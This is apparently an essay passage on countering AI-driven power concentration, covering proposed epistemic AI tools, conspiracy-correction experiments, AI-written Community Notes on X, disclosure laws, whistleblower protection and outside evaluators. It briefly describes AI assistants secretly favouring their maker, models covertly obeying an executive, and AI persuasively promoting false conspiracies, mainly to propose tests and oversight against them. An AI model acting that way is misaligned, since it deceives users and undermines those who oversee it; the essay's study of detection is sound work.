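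## Ways to spread understanding, and their weaknesses

AI tools that make information easier to find could help legislators who need to know whom military robots might obey before voting on a contract for them. Laws that protect staff who speak up, or that let outsiders inspect AI companies, could help an engineer who notices something odd in the robots' training and needs someone safe to tell. Several of these remedies already exist in some form, but hardly anyone has tested whether they limit anyone's power.

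### Four tools for finding things out

Suppose a town's only hospital may close and the local newspaper wants to investigate. Forethought's design sketches describe several AI tools that could help.

A reporter might ask a forecasting tool a question in ordinary language, such as "Will the hospital close?" This is too vague to score, so the tool would turn it into several precise questions, such as whether the emergency department will stop admitting patients before 2028. For each one, it would look up how often similar hospitals have closed, search for news about this hospital and estimate a probability. It would then report the results in plain words and warn the reporter where the precise questions differ from what she asked. Its estimates would be least reliable for questions with few precedents, which include some of the most important ones. Companies such as FutureSearch already offer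 much of this.

The newspaper might then ask what would happen if the council offered the hospital a subsidy. It could use a scenario planner, which has language models play out the situation hundreds of times, as in a wargame, to see which decisions change the outcome. The reporter could change an assumption, such as who owns the hospital, and run it again. The weakest step is judging what each move leads to. Researchers have built similar simulations, including Payne's simulations of nuclear crises, but nobody seems to have shown that they predict real disputes well.

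A tool for analysing public records could help explain why the hospital might close. It would keep a database of facts about companies and public figures, along with its earlier conclusions about them. When a news story appeared, it would compare the story with the database and list on one page what each party stands to gain. It might find that the hospital's owner also has a stake in the company that wants to build flats on the site. The hard part is choosing between plausible explanations when the deciding facts are private. The tool could make this harder, since people who expect such scrutiny will publish less. General AI assistants with web search can already do a rough version of this analysis, one question at a time.

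The newspaper has also read that the hospital loses $2 million a month. Forethought sketches a tracing tool in a companion article. The tool would break a text into separate claims and follow each one back through its citations, guessing at links that nobody wrote down. It would score every source, giving lower scores to those with a conflict of interest and those that cite each other in a circle. The reader would see a tree of sources, which in this case might end in a single slide from the hospital's owner. Errors build up with each link, so a tool that gets each one right 95% of the time would get a chain of ten entirely right only about 60% of the time. AI assistants that cite their sources already do part of this, but sourcing was the most common problem in the European broadcasters' tests of them.

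All four tools would mainly help people who have only public information. They wouldn't give the newspaper the owner's private accounts or any say over the hospital's future.

A biased tool could also mislead the reporter, so Forethought proposes public tests of AI models. In a "flip test", a tester asks an assistant to assess a lawsuit against its maker, then the same lawsuit with a rival's name substituted. If the answers differ, the assistant probably favours its maker. Lukas Finnveden suggests another test in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Testers would quiz people on questions related to a subject they had discussed with an assistant. If these people did worse than those who hadn't used it, the assistant might be misleading them. This could catch an assistant that leaves things out, such as an awkward clause in a bill, even if everything it writes is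 true.

### Whether AI can correct false beliefs

The best evidence that AI can improve people's beliefs comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

The same researchers later repeated the experiment with 2,193 Americans to find out why it works (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, with an average of about 81. An AI then argued against the theory, and the researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time.

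| What people received | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| *Experiment 1 (GPT-4)* | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| A warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| An AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| An AI instructed to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| *Experiment 2 (GPT-5.2)* | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
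| A single message written for that person | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points or so, and could have missed smaller ones. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards their theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% of those who talked about something else. The conversations also worked on people who distrusted AI and on people whose friends and family shared their belief.

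The effect is smaller when news is breaking and few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran similar conversations within 11 days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and within eight days of the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026). Belief in conspiracy theories fell about seven points more than it did among people who discussed something unrelated. It also fell more than it did among people who read a list of the known facts.

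The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the conversations about Trump, participants' odds of thinking the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden were about half those of the other groups. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on what people believed about a church shooting a few weeks later.

These results are encouraging for a crisis such as a cancelled election, when people have to judge events within days. But a secret plan to seize power would itself be a conspiracy. When the AI had few facts about the Trump shooting, it relied more on urging caution and recommending credible sources. That is usually good advice, but it could also lead people to dismiss a correct suspicion.

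AI can also spread conspiracy theories about as well as it can counter them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against theories that people were unsure about. Nearly all the theories were false.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
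| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, instructed to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

People thought the AI that misled them was more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against the theory. A later correction more than reversed the damage, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. So an AI company can make its assistant much better at spreading truth than falsehood, but the technology doesn't require it to, and the choice is up to whoever writes the assistant's instructions.

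### AI-written corrections on X

The largest test outside the laboratory is Community Notes, which X uses to correct misleading posts. Volunteers propose short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but people still rate them.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers the first seven months of AI-written notes on X. X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Most of the notes it didn't display never got enough ratings for a verdict. AI notes also took less volunteer effort, needing 304 ratings for each one displayed, compared with 908 for human notes.

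AI and people may choose different posts to write notes on, so it is fairer to compare their notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and collected 108,169 ratings of its notes and of human notes on the same posts. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI notes more helpful, though by the smallest margin on the right. But X displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. X lets AI systems see a post only after enough users have flagged it, so the human notes usually came first and attracted more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

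X's own AI writer wrote 52% of the Community Notes that X displayed in June 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs Community Notes, describes this AI writer. The number of notes displayed each day, by people and AI together, has grown by 86% since AI writers joined. But the posts on even the largest list that AI writers can work from account for only 8.1% of views on X. Forethought would like notes like these to appear across the whole internet, and estimates that writing them would cost one to ten cents per short post.

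Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote half of all visible Community Notes on X in the first three weeks of May. X created the system to broaden the range of people who correct misinformation, but he thinks power over it is passing to a tiny group. He adds that the languages and topics the notes cover reflect how that group set up its bots.

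Human raters limit this power because they can reject a biased note. But they can't rate a note that nobody wrote, and human writers may become scarcer. Indicator found that 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote notes in 2024, and that the number mostly fell in 2025. In June 2026, no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts that displayed one. If volunteers stop writing because AI does it well, X's owner could avoid corrections on a subject by having X's AI writer skip it. The AI writer's code is public, which would make this easier to detect. Outside developers can also run rival AI writers, as long as X lets them.

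### Why Hadshar favours such tools

In *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, Hadshar gives three practical reasons for working on these tools. People can build them without waiting for a new law. Some are useful even if few people adopt them. They also don't rely on governments or AI companies adopting good policies, so they could still work if political conditions turned against regulation.

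Community Notes partly supports the first reason. Hobbyists and academics built AI note writers without legislation, but only because X gave them access to its system. A tool that relies on a company's platform or model needs that company's permission.

The argument for narrow adoption is stronger. A few hundred journalists who use AI to analyse company records could publish what they find for everyone else. Lawyers and economists who trace claims to their sources could give better advice to courts and legislators. Tools that reward honesty need many more users, because politicians have little reason to fear a record of their broken promises if nobody looks at it.

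Hadshar also expects a public that understands its own interests to strengthen other institutions. If voters saw why a better-funded Congress would benefit them, Congress would be more likely to increase its own funding. Courts would be more likely to resist a president if everyone could see that an executive order was an attempt to gain power.

A second remedy adds more protection when it fails independently of the first. Suppose regulation has a 60% chance of failing and the tools have an 80% chance. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 48%. If the tools fail whenever regulation does, that chance is 60%, and the tools add no protection. The actual chance is probably somewhere in between, because a government that blocked regulation to help AI companies might also let them restrict the models on which the tools run.

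Finnveden's priorities, in Forethought's article, are more technical. They are to make AI better at understanding the world relative to building new technology, and better at persuading people of true things relative to persuading them of anything. The instruction to use only accurate arguments succeeded by the second measure. With it, GPT-4o was 2.4 times as persuasive against the mostly false theories as for them, while without it the model was about equally persuasive in both directions.

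He advises against work that AI companies will do anyway or that greater computing power will soon make obsolete. He favours having AI write and resolve huge numbers of forecasting questions, which would provide material for testing and training. He also favours research into which kinds of argument lead people to the truth on subjects where answers are hard to check. Researchers can't wait 20 years to check a long-range forecast, but they could study forecasts that resolve within a year and see which methods helped people and which misled them. They could also have a team try to mislead forecasters through their AI advisers, to see whether anyone notices.

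### Reasons for doubt

Low adoption is the most obvious problem. Forethought concedes that these tools do the most good when many people use them, and that most people won't care enough to look for them. It hopes that browsers and social networks will build the tools in. Getting organisations to adopt them is also difficult, because someone inside has to risk their reputation to push for a new tool.

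Forecasting is a discouraging precedent, because people have known for years how to make and score good probability forecasts, but few organisations do it. Finnveden guesses that the methods help, but not enough for outsiders using them to beat experienced professionals, and that professions change slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, since AI developers already measure performance with numbers and AI's advantages over human experts will keep growing.

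Many people may also not want accuracy very much. A commenter on Forethought's article about epistemics suspects that most of the work is motivating people to seek the truth. People who feel threatened look for allies and often repeat what their allies say without asking whether it is true. The conspiracy experiments are evidence against the bleakest version of this view, because good evidence changed the minds of people who cared about their beliefs. But researchers recruited those people for a study, whereas nobody would be required to use a tracing tool. The Beijing students who got free access to foreign news mostly ignored it.

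Finnveden points out one reason to act early. People who think they are right expect better methods to support their views, so they may back those methods now. They may oppose the methods once they learn that the results contradict their views.

People could also come to trust the wrong tools. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that people adopt tools they trust and trust tools that others have adopted, so a mediocre or biased early tool could be hard to replace, especially if it recommends itself. As AI takes over more software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly. Responsible organisations with little money may do better to test other people's tools and publish the results than to build their own.

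Schemers can use these tools too. A newspaper could use a record-analysis tool to find out who gains from closing a hospital, but the hospital's owner could use the same tool to find out which councillor is in debt. Journalists' discoveries benefit more people, because they are published for anyone to read, while a schemer's discovery is most useful if kept secret. Forethought thinks the tools would probably do more good than harm, particularly if many people have them, but calls this a judgement worth revisiting.

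### When a better tool widens the gap

Forethought also worries that the tools may keep improving as people spend more on inference compute, and that those who can afford the most foresight could then use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. This depends on how steeply the tools' quality rises with spending and whether the improvement levels off.

Take the earlier test of 100 questions, on which most people got 40 right, and suppose that a ministry with human analysts gets 50. A new AI tool then gives anyone who uses it a score of

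45 + *k* × log₁₀(dollars spent)

Each tenfold increase in spending adds *k* points. If a citizen spends $10 and the ministry spends $1 million, the gap is 5*k* points. The tool therefore narrows the old gap of 10 points only if *k* is below 2.

| Tool | Citizen's score | Ministry's score | Gap | Gap if the price then falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spending helps a little (*k* = 1) | 46 | 51 | 5 | 5 |
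| Extra spending helps a lot (*k* = 4) | 49 | 69 | 20 | 20 |
| Extra spending helps a lot, but nobody can score above 55 | 49 | 55 | 6 | 2 |

Everyone understands more than before in all three cases, but in the second the gap between the ministry and the citizen doubles. Lower prices don't narrow that gap, because the ministry pays less too. They narrow it only if there is a ceiling on understanding, because the ministry is already close to it and has less left to gain than the citizen.

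GPT 5.5's plateau in the FutureSim tests suggests that forecasting from ordinary news may have such a ceiling. Analyzing records may not, because someone who spends ten times as much can search ten times as many documents, any of which might contain the crucial fact.

People can share the cost of analysis they couldn't afford alone. If 100,000 citizens each put in $10, they could buy the same analysis as the ministry and all read it. Forethought estimates that software that checks every sentence for misleading language would cost at least $1, and perhaps hundreds of dollars, for each hour of reading. That is too much for one reader, but a newspaper could check each article once for all its readers. Citizens already pay for shared analysis through legislatures, courts and public auditors, so the quality of those institutions' AI may matter more than the quality of the AI individuals can buy.

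### Access, disclosure and inspection

Institutional remedies try to reduce secrecy or give AI to people whose job is to check the powerful.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access for legislatures, courts and auditors | A government that understands far more than those who oversee it | Private data, and people's loss of economic leverage |
| Disclosure laws | Secrecy about safety tests and training data | Use of AI for trading or political strategy |
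| Whistleblower protection | Secret plans and hidden bias that staff notice | Confusion that nobody intends |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Secrecy about unreleased models | Who gets to use those models |

Finnveden argues in Forethought's article that if AI analysis becomes powerful enough, AI companies, governments and opposition parties may all need it at about the same time so that they can check one another. The same applies to other branches of government. If a finance ministry used a new model to forecast a tax cut's effects, public auditors with the same model could look for flaws before the vote. Finnveden also wants a non-partisan agency to review the government's use of AI for analysis. Several expert bodies with different political leanings would, in this proposal, give everyone somebody they trust to check an AI system.

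The American system of early access doesn't guarantee equal access, and congressional staff or an opposition party might have to wait for the public release. Even with equal access, auditors with an excellent model would still need a ministry's files, and a court could only rule on cases that someone brings. If one company supplied every branch, the branches might all share the same hidden bias, so they would need models from different developers.

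Disclosure laws require AI companies to tell outsiders more, mostly about safety. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to release a report with each new frontier model. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details but have to describe and justify what they remove. They must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state, but the public can't see these. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train general-purpose models. This could help researchers look for state propaganda in the data, though a summary won't list every article.

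A company could obey all these laws and still reveal very little about how well its best model plans election campaigns, or whether the model's answers favour the company. Three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by early December 2026, wouldn't necessarily change this. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, according to Transformer, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Unless the results were published, only the government would learn more.

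Whistleblowers can reveal things that no law requires a company to publish. California protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their managers. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company. But the law doesn't clearly protect someone who goes to a newspaper, or who reports that a model secretly favours its maker. Better protection could make plots much riskier. In the earlier example, ten plotters each had a 2% chance of exposing the plot, which gave an 18% chance that it would be found out. If each person's chance were 4%, the total would rise to 34%.

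Outside evaluators can look for problems without waiting for an employee to come forward. Early in 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't see the removed material, but a statement like this at least lets them know whether it matters.

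METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, its staff saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, read a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. When METR revised its review, it published both versions and described the differences.

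In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

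Even narrow redactions can remove a lot of information, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed. Delays matter too, because if a company's lead lasts three months, a report published two months late leaves the public little time to respond.

These evaluators have access because the companies agreed to it, unlike bank examiners, whose regulator can force a bank to hand over its records. METR's work so far has mainly concerned AI that might act against its developer's wishes or speed up AI research. Evaluators looking for a model that secretly obeyed a chief executive would have to investigate the person who gave them access.
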